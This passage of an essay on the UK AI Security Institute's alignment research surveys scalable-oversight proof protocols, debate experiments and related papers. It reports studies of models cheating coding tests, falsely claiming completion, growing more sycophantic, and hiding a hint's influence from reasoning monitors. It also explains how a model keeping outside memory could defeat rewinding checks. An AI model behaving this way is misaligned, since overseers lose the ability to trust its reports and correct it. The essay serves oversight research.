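*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which only works on a machine the verifier controls. All four authors work on proof systems. Ziyi Guan and Xi are at MIT, and Ron Rothblum is at the Technion and the company Succinct. They credit the US National Science Foundation and the Alignment Project for support, and Rothblum was also supported by ARIA, which backs the Alignment Project.

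A developer can save an AI model's state, ask the model a question, then restore the state and ask a different one. This works for the same reason as cross-examination in debate, but the verifier asks the questions instead of an opponent. The paper calls the result a rewindable interactive proof.

Rewinding a model resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms, a set-up that complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. Guan and colleagues show that both set-ups can be used to prove the same things, but that rewinding can be much more reliable. Suppose a verifier asks a rewindable model 100 questions and rejects a false claim two times in three. After the standard conversion to two separate models, the verifier is guaranteed to reject the claim only one time in 150.

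In the protocol, the AI first works out the claimed answer to every oracle question and encodes a record of the whole computation. The verifier then saves the AI's state. To read part of the record, it restores that state and asks for only that part. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and that one request, so the record is effectively fixed even though the AI never sends it. The verifier reads a few parts this way to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. It then picks some oracle questions at random, reads the recorded answers and asks the real oracle the same questions.

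The theorem applies to an ε-robust computation with *n* input bits, *m* output bits and *S* gates, as long as each question to the oracle is short. In the list, Õ leaves out constants and powers of the logarithm of *n* + *m* + *S*, and O leaves out only constants.

- An honest AI always convinces the verifier. A dishonest one succeeds at most one time in three, even with unlimited computing power.
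- The verifier makes O(1/ε) oracle queries and runs in time Õ(*n* + *m* + 1/ε).
- The honest AI runs in time O(*n* + *m* + *S*) + Õ(1/ε), so proving the result takes a constant factor more work than computing it, plus a term for the spot checks.
- The verifier first has to study the circuit, which takes time Õ(*n* + *m* + *S*), but it can reuse that work for every later input.

Half of the one-in-three chance of error comes from the spot checks. If ε is 0.1, the verifier makes 18 of them and has at most a one-in-six chance of missing every lie. The other sixth covers the chance that the verifier accepts a faulty record from the AI. To reduce the error, the verifier restores the model to its starting point and runs the protocol again. After 26 runs, a false claim has less than one chance in a trillion of passing every time.

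The guarantee fails if the model has any memory outside the snapshot. A model acting as an agent could write the first question to a file or a website, read it after the verifier restores the earlier state, and so know what it had already said. A developer would have to restore everything the model can write to, including other models it can talk to. That seems feasible for the sealed datacentre in the alignment team's safety case sketch, but it wouldn't work for an agent on the open internet.

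### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues implemented the protocol, using AI tools for large parts of the code, and ran two experiments. The first used the judge from the 2018 debate paper, a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels. They fixed an image and a candidate digit, showed the classifier many random sets of six pixels from the image, and asked whether more than half of its guesses matched the digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million.

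The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size. This follows from how robust the images are. In the median case, a liar would have to change about 31% of the classifier's answers to change the result, so each spot check has about a 31% chance of finding a lie. The chance of missing every lie in 77 checks is 0.69<sup>77</sup>, or less than one in two trillion.

The savings in time were smaller. With 256 sets of pixels, the verifier took nearly 7,000 times as long as doing the computation itself. The two times were equal at about seven million sets, and at 67 million the verifier took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. These comparisons are unfavorable to the protocol because the classifier's answers were stored in a table and could be looked up almost instantly. If a person or a large model had to answer each question,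 the number of queries would matter far more than anything else.

However, the verifier didn't need the protocol for this task. As Guan and colleagues point out, it could have picked about 76 sets of pixels at random, queried the classifier on them and counted its answers, without a prover. The protocol is useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than count them, or uses them to choose the next query, and the test did neither. Guan and colleagues also selected 50 images that were already robust enough. The experiment shows that the code works and what resources it needs, but not that real oversight tasks are robust.

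For the second experiment, they took Flock, a proof system that Rothblum had designed with two others, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. Flock proves that someone has correctly computed large batches of a hash function. Its prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster with rewinding. On the largest batch, it took 10.6 seconds on one processor core, compared with 19.8 seconds for the original.

The rewindable prover saves time partly because it doesn't have to fingerprint long records and works out some parts only when the verifier asks for them. It also needs a smaller margin of safety. An attacker can keep trying forged proofs against Flock in private until one works, so Flock aims for 128 bits of security. A rewindable prover gets only one try per run, with the verifier watching, so Guan and colleagues think 40 bits are enough. The comparison is fair for a developer who controls the machine,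 but unlike rewinding, Flock also works for people who don't trust each other's computers. The computation in this test consults no oracle, so the result isn't evidence about human judgment.

### Proofs that don't rely on hard problems

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer could check OpenAI's proof step by step, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of short conditions. Many results in complexity theory depended on the hypothesis. Guan and colleagues cite the refutation as a reason to be wary of basing AI oversight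 on cryptography. They also cite a new algorithm that, assuming the refutation is correct, solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in less than exponential time. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on that problem being hard.

The refutation doesn't break hash trees, which rely on a different belief, that nobody can find two records with the same fingerprint. That belief may well be true, but experts had also been confident about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cryptographers usually worry that an outsider will find a faster algorithm, but in AI oversight the system under examination might find one. It could then send the fingerprint of one record and reveal entries from another without the verifier noticing.

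The fastest protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* have this weakness because they are secure only against a prover with limited computing power. The rewinding protocol doesn't assume that limit, but it does require the developer to be able to restore everything, which engineers can at least inspect and test. A model good enough at hacking might still prevent a full restore, so the argument for trusting the answer also depends on the security of the machine.

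### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

Debate can also work without hardness assumptions. Li, Xun and Lijie Chen worked with Brown-Cohen to design a protocol whose guarantee holds however much computing power Alice has. They used ideas from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. According to the paper's acknowledgments, Li was supported by a grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, and Xun by an institute funded by the National Science Foundation. The acknowledgments list no funding from the Alignment Project.

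In their example, an AI has written a piece of social science and says its statistical method is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them support the method. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one-in-four chance of picking a false claim, even though he doesn't know which ones are false.

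Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob has only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately. She loses even if exactly 50 papers really support her, so she has to find a less sensitive argument or give up the claim.

Bob needs a general way to measure how fragile an argument is. He gives every sub-claim *i* a weight *t<sub>i</sub>*, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can:

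$$\rho = \min \left\{ \sum_i t_i \;:\; t_i \geq 0, \;\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1 \text{ for every } B \text{ that changes the conclusion} \right\}.$$

Complexity theorists call this number fractional block sensitivity. In the first example, Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second example, ρ is 50. Alice loses if her argument's ρ is above the agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight, and when Alice is lying he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. Li and colleagues show that ρ measures the same thing as stability in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols handle the same problems.

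If the sub-claim that Bob picks is still too hard for a person to judge, Alice splits it again, and after *d* rounds a human checks the last sub-claim. The chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is one in 64, so 293 debates, each with one question for a human, are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. If every claim has *q* = 99 sub-claims, the full argument has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> = 99<sup>3</sup>, or 970,299, claims at the bottom.

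Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for black-box human judgment, which means that a cleverer Bob couldn't manage with far fewer questions. In the example with 66 papers, suppose Bob and the judge check *m* papers, chosen by any method. Each paper has some chance of being checked, and those chances add up to at most *m*. If the 17 false claims are the ones least likely to be checked, the chance of finding any of them is at most 17*m*/66, or about *m*/4. Over three rounds with ρ = 4, the same reasoning gives a chance of at most *m*/64. Bob and the judge therefore need at least 52 questions to be right at least nine times in ten, whether or not Alice is lying.

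The bound applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask. If Bob searches all 970,299 claims himself, he can name a false one and the human has to answer only once. The older doubly-efficient debate protocol keeps the human's work low in this way, but the search makes it too slow for large arguments.

For a rule as simple as a majority vote, Bob's part is so mechanical that an ordinary computer program could play it. The protocol then hardly needs a second AI, which brings it close to what Chen, Kalai and Xi were trying to achieve. Li and colleagues point out that robustness in the MIT sense is a special case of low ρ. The main remaining difference is that the MIT protocol needs a complete description of the computation before it starts, whereas in debate Alice can break the problem down as she goes.

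### How far this is from training a model

None of the four papers uses its protocol to train a model. In the only one with experiments, Guan and colleagues trained the small digit classifier to serve as the oracle, and the prover is a conventional program that evaluates circuits. *How to Avoid Debate* ends with the question of how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do, since its verifier has an exact description of the computation and lacks only the power to run it. The rewinding protocol also requires such a description. Nobody can write a circuit for "produce a good research plan", and developers most need help overseeing tasks like that.

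Debate with a limit on ρ comes closer, because it needs only an agreed rule for combining the answers to sub-claims. But an honest Alice must know the right answer to every sub-claim she proposes, as in prover-estimator debate. The claim must also have a sturdy argument at every level.

These theorems also need to allow for people who make mistakes when they check things, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) does. Zhang and Sedoc are at New York University's business school and Foster is at Amazon. In their model, each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

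This would affect a protocol like the one in the digit experiment, which rejects a result if a single spot check disagrees. Suppose an honest AI correctly predicts an expert's answers except when the expert makes a mistake, which happens on 2% of questions. The AI would pass all 76 checks only about 22% of the time. The verifier could probably fix this by allowing a few failures, since a liar in that experiment would fail about 24 of the 76 checks and the honest AI only one or two. But the theorem assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, so someone would have to prove a new version.

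According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Something similar to debate has been used in large-scale training, though. Li and colleagues mention DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose developers used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. That training doesn't follow any of the protocols described here, and Li and colleagues' theorems don't apply to it. But it suggests that a developer could try the protocol with a limit on ρ fairly soon, at least on tasks where people can agree how to combine the sub-claims.

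### Whether the theorists would have come anyway

Kalai's group was interested before there was any grant money. The rewinding paper's reference list gives an access date of 26 June 2025 for Irving and Marshall's post on relativisation, almost five weeks before AISI launched the fund. Both of the group's papers take their main problem from the post and quote its demand that results must relativise. The alignment team had put its question in terms that a cryptographer could recognise.

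The subject was also close to the group's existing work. Researchers had been applying interactive proofs to machine learning since at least 2021. Guan and two others proved that single-prover methods can't work for every computation with an oracle, and that result was unrelated to the Alignment Project's call for proposals. The group would probably have written something like *How to Avoid Debate* without the fund, perhaps later.

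The second paper is better evidence of the grant's value. Kalai and Xi kept working on the problem, brought in Guan and Rothblum, and spent time on software and experiments that a theory paper doesn't need. Money helps with that kind of work. The acknowledgments don't list how much each funder gave or what it paid for, so we can't tell from them whether the paper would have existed without the Alignment Project.

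The other theorists came to this work through people in the field. Newman and Szegedy wrote their paper with Irving and Marshall. Li, Xun and Lijie Chen corrected the theorem for prover-estimator debate and then designed a better protocol with Brown-Cohen. Apparently they needed only an interesting problem, a collaborator who knew the field, and ordinary research funding from elsewhere.

Four papers are too few to show how well the fund recruited, and most of its 60 projects may have published little by then. But in these cases, AISI's published questions and its researchers' collaborations seem to have mattered at least as much as its grants. The theorists could also work on the subject with little risk to their careers, because a new kind of interactive proof or a link to circuit size is worth publishing even if nobody uses it to train an AI.

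## Experiments and other practical alignment problems

The alignment team published much more theory about debate than experiments with it. AISI asked for a trial of prover-estimator debate, but nobody seems to have published one. As of 26 October 2026, AISI had announced no experiment with debate on language models or people on its blog. The closest funded work is the rewinding test by Kalai's group, which used a small digit classifier in place of human judgment. Most recent measurements of debate therefore come from universities. Researchers at the institute ran more experiments on the related question of what a model learns when developers reward it for the wrong thing.

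### Debates between language models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one as the gap between them grows. The four researchers, all at MIT, had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard". In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a flaw another model planted in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

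They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. Then they compared each model's skill at a game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

Debate did best. More capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This was so on three of the four sets of questions, and on the last neither side improved much. Backdoor Code went the other way, with attackers gaining more from extra ability than auditors did. (The stronger attackers mostly wrote backdoors that worked more often. Once a backdoor worked, it was no harder to spot.)

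From these ratings, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer started 400 points behind in general ability. They estimated 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by choosing between the two sides at random.

The estimates allow for a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps doesn't always help. For example, an overseer might be 500 points behind the strong system in general ability and 300 behind at the game, with skill at the game rising point for point with ability. If it oversaw the strong system directly, it would succeed about 15% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps would succeed 43% of the time, and both would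 succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, all three steps would succeed 16% of the time.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried replacing the contest with cooperation. In their method, two expert models that disagree look for the crux, meaning the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

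They took difficult multiple-choice questions, many of them at graduate level, and kept 620 on which exactly one of the two experts was right. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker. Discussions lasted at most five turns. Averaged over all the conditions, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers |
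|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads each expert's case separately | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| The better expert's own first answer | 64.6% |

In eight of the 12 conditions, debate did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. Cooperation beat debate in ten of the 12. The gain was 21.3 points when the experts were GLM and Kimi, but only 4.3 when they were GPT-4o and Claude. With GPT-4o and Claude, showing the judge separate arguments beat both debate and cooperation. With stronger judges, debate beat cooperation by about three points.

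It's doubtful how much of this is oversight. The experts ended in agreement on nearly every question, and when they agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so it almost never rejected a false answer they agreed on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are broadly honest and say that neither method is safe against a model that isn't. For honest models, cooperation looks like a good way to settle disagreements. But Irving and colleagues designed debate for the case where one of the models may be lying, which the experiment doesn't cover.

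Jiang and colleagues also make the fair complaint that most of the older evidence for debate comes from tests in which the debaters could read a text and the judge couldn't. That judge needs someone to quote the right passage, whereas with very capable AI, people's problem will be that they have all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument. If he is right, we can't conclude much from these experiments, whether the results are good or bad. A bad result may only mean that today's debaters can't sustain a long argument. A good result may be just as misleading, because the same weakness would keep them from building the long, tangled argument that defeated Barnes's human debaters.

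This is a reasonable point, but it lets supporters of debate blame almost any failure on weak models. Irving proposes finding other ways to study systems that don't exist yet, which he calls "buying the future". AI companies mostly do this by experimenting on the strongest models they can train. Researchers can also work out on paper how a stronger model would behave, or design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to matter later. To study obfuscated arguments without a superhuman model, an experimenter could give both debaters a false argument whose flaw only the experimenter knows, and count how often the dishonest debater wins.

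### What people can judge

A human makes the final judgment in the team's debate protocols, and the theorems don't show how good that judgment is. In *Cognitive Science*, a part of its grant call, AISI asked psychologists to study this. It described an AI that knows more than the people rating its answers, on tasks where some answers are better than others even if the raters can't immediately tell, and asked what would make the ratings more accurate.

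One question was whether to give more weight to ratings people feel sure about. Suppose three people independently judge whether an answer is correct, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right about 79% of the time. Weighting each vote by the person's reliability means the best rater always outweighs the other two, so the group is right 90% of the time.

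However, the developer sees only how confident people say they are. If the confident rater is no more accurate than the others, the weighted vote is right 60% of the time, compared with about 65% for a plain majority. So the method helps only if more confident ratings tend to be more accurate. AISI suggested applying it to one person's more and less confident ratings as well as to different people.

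Several other questions were about how to organise the raters' work. Raters might do better if they discussed an answer before rating it, though a persuasive rater could spread a mistake. More time to think might improve each rating but leave the developer with fewer of them. According to research AISI cited, people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard questions, because thinking longer helps most with the ones in between. AISI wanted to know whether people do this when they rate AI.

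AISI also asked how raters use help from an AI assistant. A rater may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and the right amount of trust depends on how accurate the assistant is. People often judge human experts by their tone and apparent confidence, sometimes successfully. AISI asked whether AI models produce similar signals, perhaps ones that researchers could find by looking inside the network. It also asked whether raters who can question the strong model choose the most informative questions.

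Several proposals were directly about debate. Besides the experiments on cross-examination, AISI wanted to know whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model was right when one tried to expose flaws in the other's argument. It also asked for a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and for stability tests, which check whether small changes to a protocol's inputs change the outcome. The stability tests seem among the most useful experiments on the list, because the team had no evidence that ordinary arguments are stable. They would also be fairly cheap to run, since they need people and good questions but no large model.

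The call lists good questions, and AISI funded cognitive science projects to work on them, but its blog had announced no findings from those projects by late October 2026. AISI made the awards only eight months earlier, and a careful study with human participants can easily take longer than that.

### Training a model to answer consistently

Human ratings are expensive and unreliable, so training that doesn't use them is appealing. One method, consistency training, rewards a model for behaving the same way when only something irrelevant has changed. For instance, a model should give the same answer whether or not the user mentions which answer they prefer. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, another part of the grant call, described this as a form of scalable oversight without supervision.

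Consistency training risks making a model more consistently bad. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at AISI in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using 108 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it. They started from open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, gave them four kinds of bad behaviour, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

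Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, started at 78% on average and rose by 4 to 8 percentage points under four of the five methods in the paper's main results table. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, started at 76% and fell under all five. One method cut it by 28 points on average, but the standard deviation was 29 points, so results varied widely between runs. Broad misalignment started at 18% and mostly stayed the same or fell a little.

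Training a model towards the majority of three of its own answers might make a flaw worse by reinforcing whatever the model already does most. If 78% of its answers are sycophantic, the majority will be sycophantic about 88% of the time. If only 18% of its answers are bad, the majority will be bad about 9% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, since reward hacking was almost as common as sycophancy at the start and became less common. A developer would have to test each method on each flaw, which would require knowing which flaws the model had.

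A second paper, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found a problem with what models write while they reason. It began from a standard version of consistency training, which takes the model's full response to a question without a hint and trains the model to give the same response when the hint is there. David Africa was the co-author from AISI.

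The response without the hint never mentions a hint, so the training discourages the model both from being influenced and from saying that it has been influenced. The model may learn to stop mentioning the influence better than it learns to resist it. A developer who checks the model's reasoning for bad influences would then see readable text that omits the hint's influence, and would find nothing wrong.

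Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, looks only at how often the model follows the hint. They sample many answers to the question with the hint and many without it. In their example, the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% of the time without. Each answer to the version with the hint then earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where *p* is 0.40, *p*<sub>ref</sub> is 0.05, and *T* is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. Following the hint costs the model 0.21 and ignoring it earns 0.14. The reward shrinks towards zero as the two rates come together. Nothing in the formula depends on the reasoning, so the model can mention the hint or not.

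They compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. In training, the hint was always an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on harder questions with that kind of hint and five other kinds, such as a wrong answer the user suggested or worked examples with mistakes.

Both methods made the models less likely to follow the kind of hint they had trained on, and the standard method had the larger effect. With Llama, the two methods did equally well on the five new kinds of hint. With GPT OSS, only rate matching reduced the average across those five. The standard method made GPT OSS much more likely to follow one of the new hints, the only one that came in a conversation of several turns.

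The two methods differed most clearly in their effect on the models' reasoning. Imran and colleagues looked at questions where the hint seemed to have changed the answer, and checked whether the response mentioned the hint. The standard method made these mentions substantially less common in both models. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce them on any of the five new hints, though it made GPT OSS mention the trained hint less often.

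This measure compares one answer given with the hint to one given without it, so it also counts answers that changed by chance. A model has no reason to mention a hint that didn't affect it. When training makes a model less likely to follow hints, chance accounts for more of the remaining changes, and mentions become rarer even if the model hides nothing. But chance doesn't easily explain the results on the new hints, where both methods weakened Llama's tendency to follow the hints by about the same amount and only the standard method reduced the mentions.

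Rate matching used 64 training questions, whereas the standard method needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching took more computing because it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all. It also relies on a classifier that can recognise the unwanted behaviour, which is easy for a multiple-choice answer but much harder for bias in a research plan.

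*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), from outside the institute, reports another limit. Consistency training made models follow cues less without teaching them to tell which cues deserve attention. A model that has learned to ignore users' remarks about its answers may also ignore corrections.

### Does cheating make a model worse in other ways?

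In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved in other situations. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later study by outside researchers, Anthropic's models consistently pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work across the company's tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody trained the models to do those things. This result would worry anyone who relies on reinforcement learning, since almost every scoring system has some flaw that a model can exploit.

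Outsiders couldn't examine Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Sid Black and two colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with open models in early 2026. They were on the Model Transparency team, which is separate from the alignment team. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The tasks were programming problems whose automatic tests had three loopholes. One let a program stop early and report success.

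In some runs, the instructions described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the others, the instructions didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers had already trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described them.

All four models learned to cheat in the first set-up, even though they were asked not to. In the second, only the Olmo models did. Wider misalignment was uneven. In the worst run that used the invented documents, a small Olmo model behaved badly 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. The rate was 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, which accounts for about five sixths of the average, and no more than 5.5% on any other test. A comparison model given the same training with the loopholes closed also became slightly more prone to bad behaviour.

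For two of the models, reading the invented documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic hadn't seen. This suggests that some of the misalignment may come from what a model reads about cheating rather than from the cheating itself. When the outside study used reinforcement learning without the documents, the models cheated but didn't show the severe misalignment.

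Black and colleagues suspected that three loopholes were too few, because a model can memorise three tricks without learning to look for tricks everywhere. A wider variety of loopholes might produce that general habit, and with it the misalignment that Anthropic found. This is plausible but untested.

They found another case of misleading reasoning. During training, developers often apply a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. With a larger penalty, some models wrote ordinary-looking reasoning about how to solve the problem and then cheated. The researchers compared only a few runs and didn't claim that the penalty was the cause. When a forum commenter deleted the reasoning of one of the released models, it still cheated in 20 samples out of 20, so the reasoning seems to have had little to do with the decision to cheat.

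This doesn't refute Anthropic's findings, since its models and tasks were different, but developers can't assume that cheating will always spread, or that it won't. AISI released its models and data so that others could study when cheating spreads, which they can't do with Anthropic's private models. An independent public body has an advantage over a company in this kind of work.

### Leaving the research to AI

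If alignment research is slow and few people can do it, AI systems might do much of it. A popular plan starts with an AI agent that people are confident isn't scheming. The agent helps show that a slightly more capable successor is safe, the successor does the same for the next one, and people gradually hand over the work.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (2026), who all worked at AISI, argue that automating alignment research could end in disaster even if none of the AI agents attempts sabotage. They worry that the research will look convincing but contain mistakes that nobody catches, leading people to deploy a dangerous system in good faith.

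They start by distinguishing "crisp" tasks, which have answers that experts can check, such as mathematical proofs, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment is systematically wrong about them, and alignment research has many tasks of this kind. A developer can't release a powerful AI to see whether it does something terrible, so researchers test weaker models or use artificial situations instead. Someone then has to decide how well the results apply to the real system.

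In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for AISI's alignment team, Griffin (2026) writes that people who work on making AI more capable can run the system and see whether it does better, but in alignment the most informative test may be too dangerous to run. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment researchers can't rely on the usual cycle of making and correcting mistakes, at least for the mistakes that matter most.

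Human researchers have the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues think that AI will make it worse, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI agents also make odd mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model it is evaluating that this is a test. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may rest on ideas that no person can follow.

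Models already make cruder mistakes. When researchers gave them impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Reviewers can catch most such errors at present because it is easy to check whether a program works. It is much harder to check whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one.

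Even if every paper is right, people can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand, an honest model always passes each paper's test, and a schemer passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes bring the chance of scheming down to about one in 1,000.

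Now suppose all ten papers depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a schemer passes every test. The chance of scheming after ten passes is then about one in six, though nothing in any individual paper has changed. In a large body of AI research, perhaps nobody knows which assumptions the papers share, and agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share many.

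This is also a criticism of the team's own methods. Debate splits a claim into parts, and some of those will be fuzzy too, such as how relevant a certain experiment is. Existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine many uncertain judgments that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues say that no current scalable oversight protocol is suitable for assessing the safety of a whole system from such evidence. The alternative is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgment carries over to harder ones, but someone would have to be able to mark the harder tasks to find out whether it has.

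There are two good replies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so they should be fairly optimistic about evaluating this part of alignment. Anthropic (2026) reasoned similarly when it chose problems for its own automated researchers that August. It picked failures such as deception and obedience to malicious prompts, for which public tests already exist, and contrasted them with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure. This would let AI do a lot of useful work. Bowkis and colleagues can agree with all of this, but somebody still has to judge whether good scores on those tests mean that a more capable system is safe.

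The strongest reply seems to be from a commenter on the forum summary of the paper, who argued that people don't treat an untrustworthy assistant's work as if they had done it themselves. They'll know that some AI research is bad without knowing which, so they'll discount all of it. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones would. The main harm would be wasted effort, and there would be less false confidence than Bowkis and colleagues fear.

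Careful researchers would probably behave that way. It is less clear that a company would if it had a new model ready, a competitor close behind and many reassuring papers. If the commenter is right, the plan also fails more slowly, as capabilities research gets clear results and speeds up while alignment research produces a lot of evidence that nobody can rely on.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could show how serious the problem is. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a finished project that is too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Or they could ask non-experts to supervise work that experts can mark afterwards. The results would give people some idea of how heavily to discount AI research.

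## How people learn oversight research through the institute

Somebody has to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, whether people or AI systems produced it, and few people have had much practice. Newcomers could pick up the alignment team's problems, and some of its judgment, in six ways:

| Channel | Who teaches | How long it lasts | What the learner leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job on the team | Managers, research directors and colleagues | As long as the job | Papers, and practice in choosing problems |
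| A joint paper | Co-authors from the institute | Usually months | A paper and a working relationship |
| A research sponsor | An expert whom AISI assigns | Three or four weeks | A full grant proposal |
| Support during a grant | An expert, typically in a monthly call | Mostly six months to two years | Results and a final report |
| The Alignment Conference | Speakers and other guests | A few days | Contacts and an overview of the field |
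| Published problem lists | Nobody | As long as the reader likes | A problem stated in the terms of the reader's own field |

Anyone can read an open question about debate in five minutes, but judging whether it is worth a year's work is much harder. People mostly learn that judgment by trying things alongside someone who has already made the mistakes. Even experts can be slow to understand a problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years ago.

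### Working on the team

A job on the team offered the longest training. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised for a research manager to give the alignment researchers regular feedback and coaching. The head of the workstream and research directors such as Irving and Yarin Gal would mentor the manager. Staff had reading groups and spent Friday afternoons on "deep learning", which may have meant neural networks or intensive study.

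The team also recommended grants and supervised the research those grants funded. A junior researcher who reads many proposals and has to defend a choice between them probably gets more practice at judging research than most doctoral students do.

The acknowledgements in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the written version of a talk by Irving, suggest how people learned from him day to day. Irving drafted the content and gave the talk, and Edmund Lau, a researcher at the institute, then wrote most of the text. Cameron Holmes and David Africa contributed to it, and Charlie Griffin, Simon Marshall, Will Kirby and Marie Buhl reviewed the draft. Writing up a senior colleague's talk for colleagues to review is a good way to find gaps in one's understanding of the argument.

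In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving told people early in their careers that they could be "mentored by world-class research leaders" at AISI, and he asked experienced researchers to come and do his job. Both fit his view that AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. He didn't explain why, but pay is probably part of the reason. AISI offered the research manager £105,000 to £145,000 a year, and more than half of the top figure was a special allowance for technical staff. It hoped for someone from a team that had made several "exceptional scientific breakthroughs", and people like that can probably earn far more at an AI company.

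The shortage limits how much mentoring anyone gets. By the end, Irving spent about a fifth of his technical advising on alignment, or at most one day a week. If he had split that day evenly among the seven colleagues who worked on the written version of his talk, each would have had about an hour. Juniors can learn a lot from one another, but they may also pick up the blind spots of the one or two senior people they see. The groupthink that Irving saw inside AI companies could easily arise in a small team built around one researcher.

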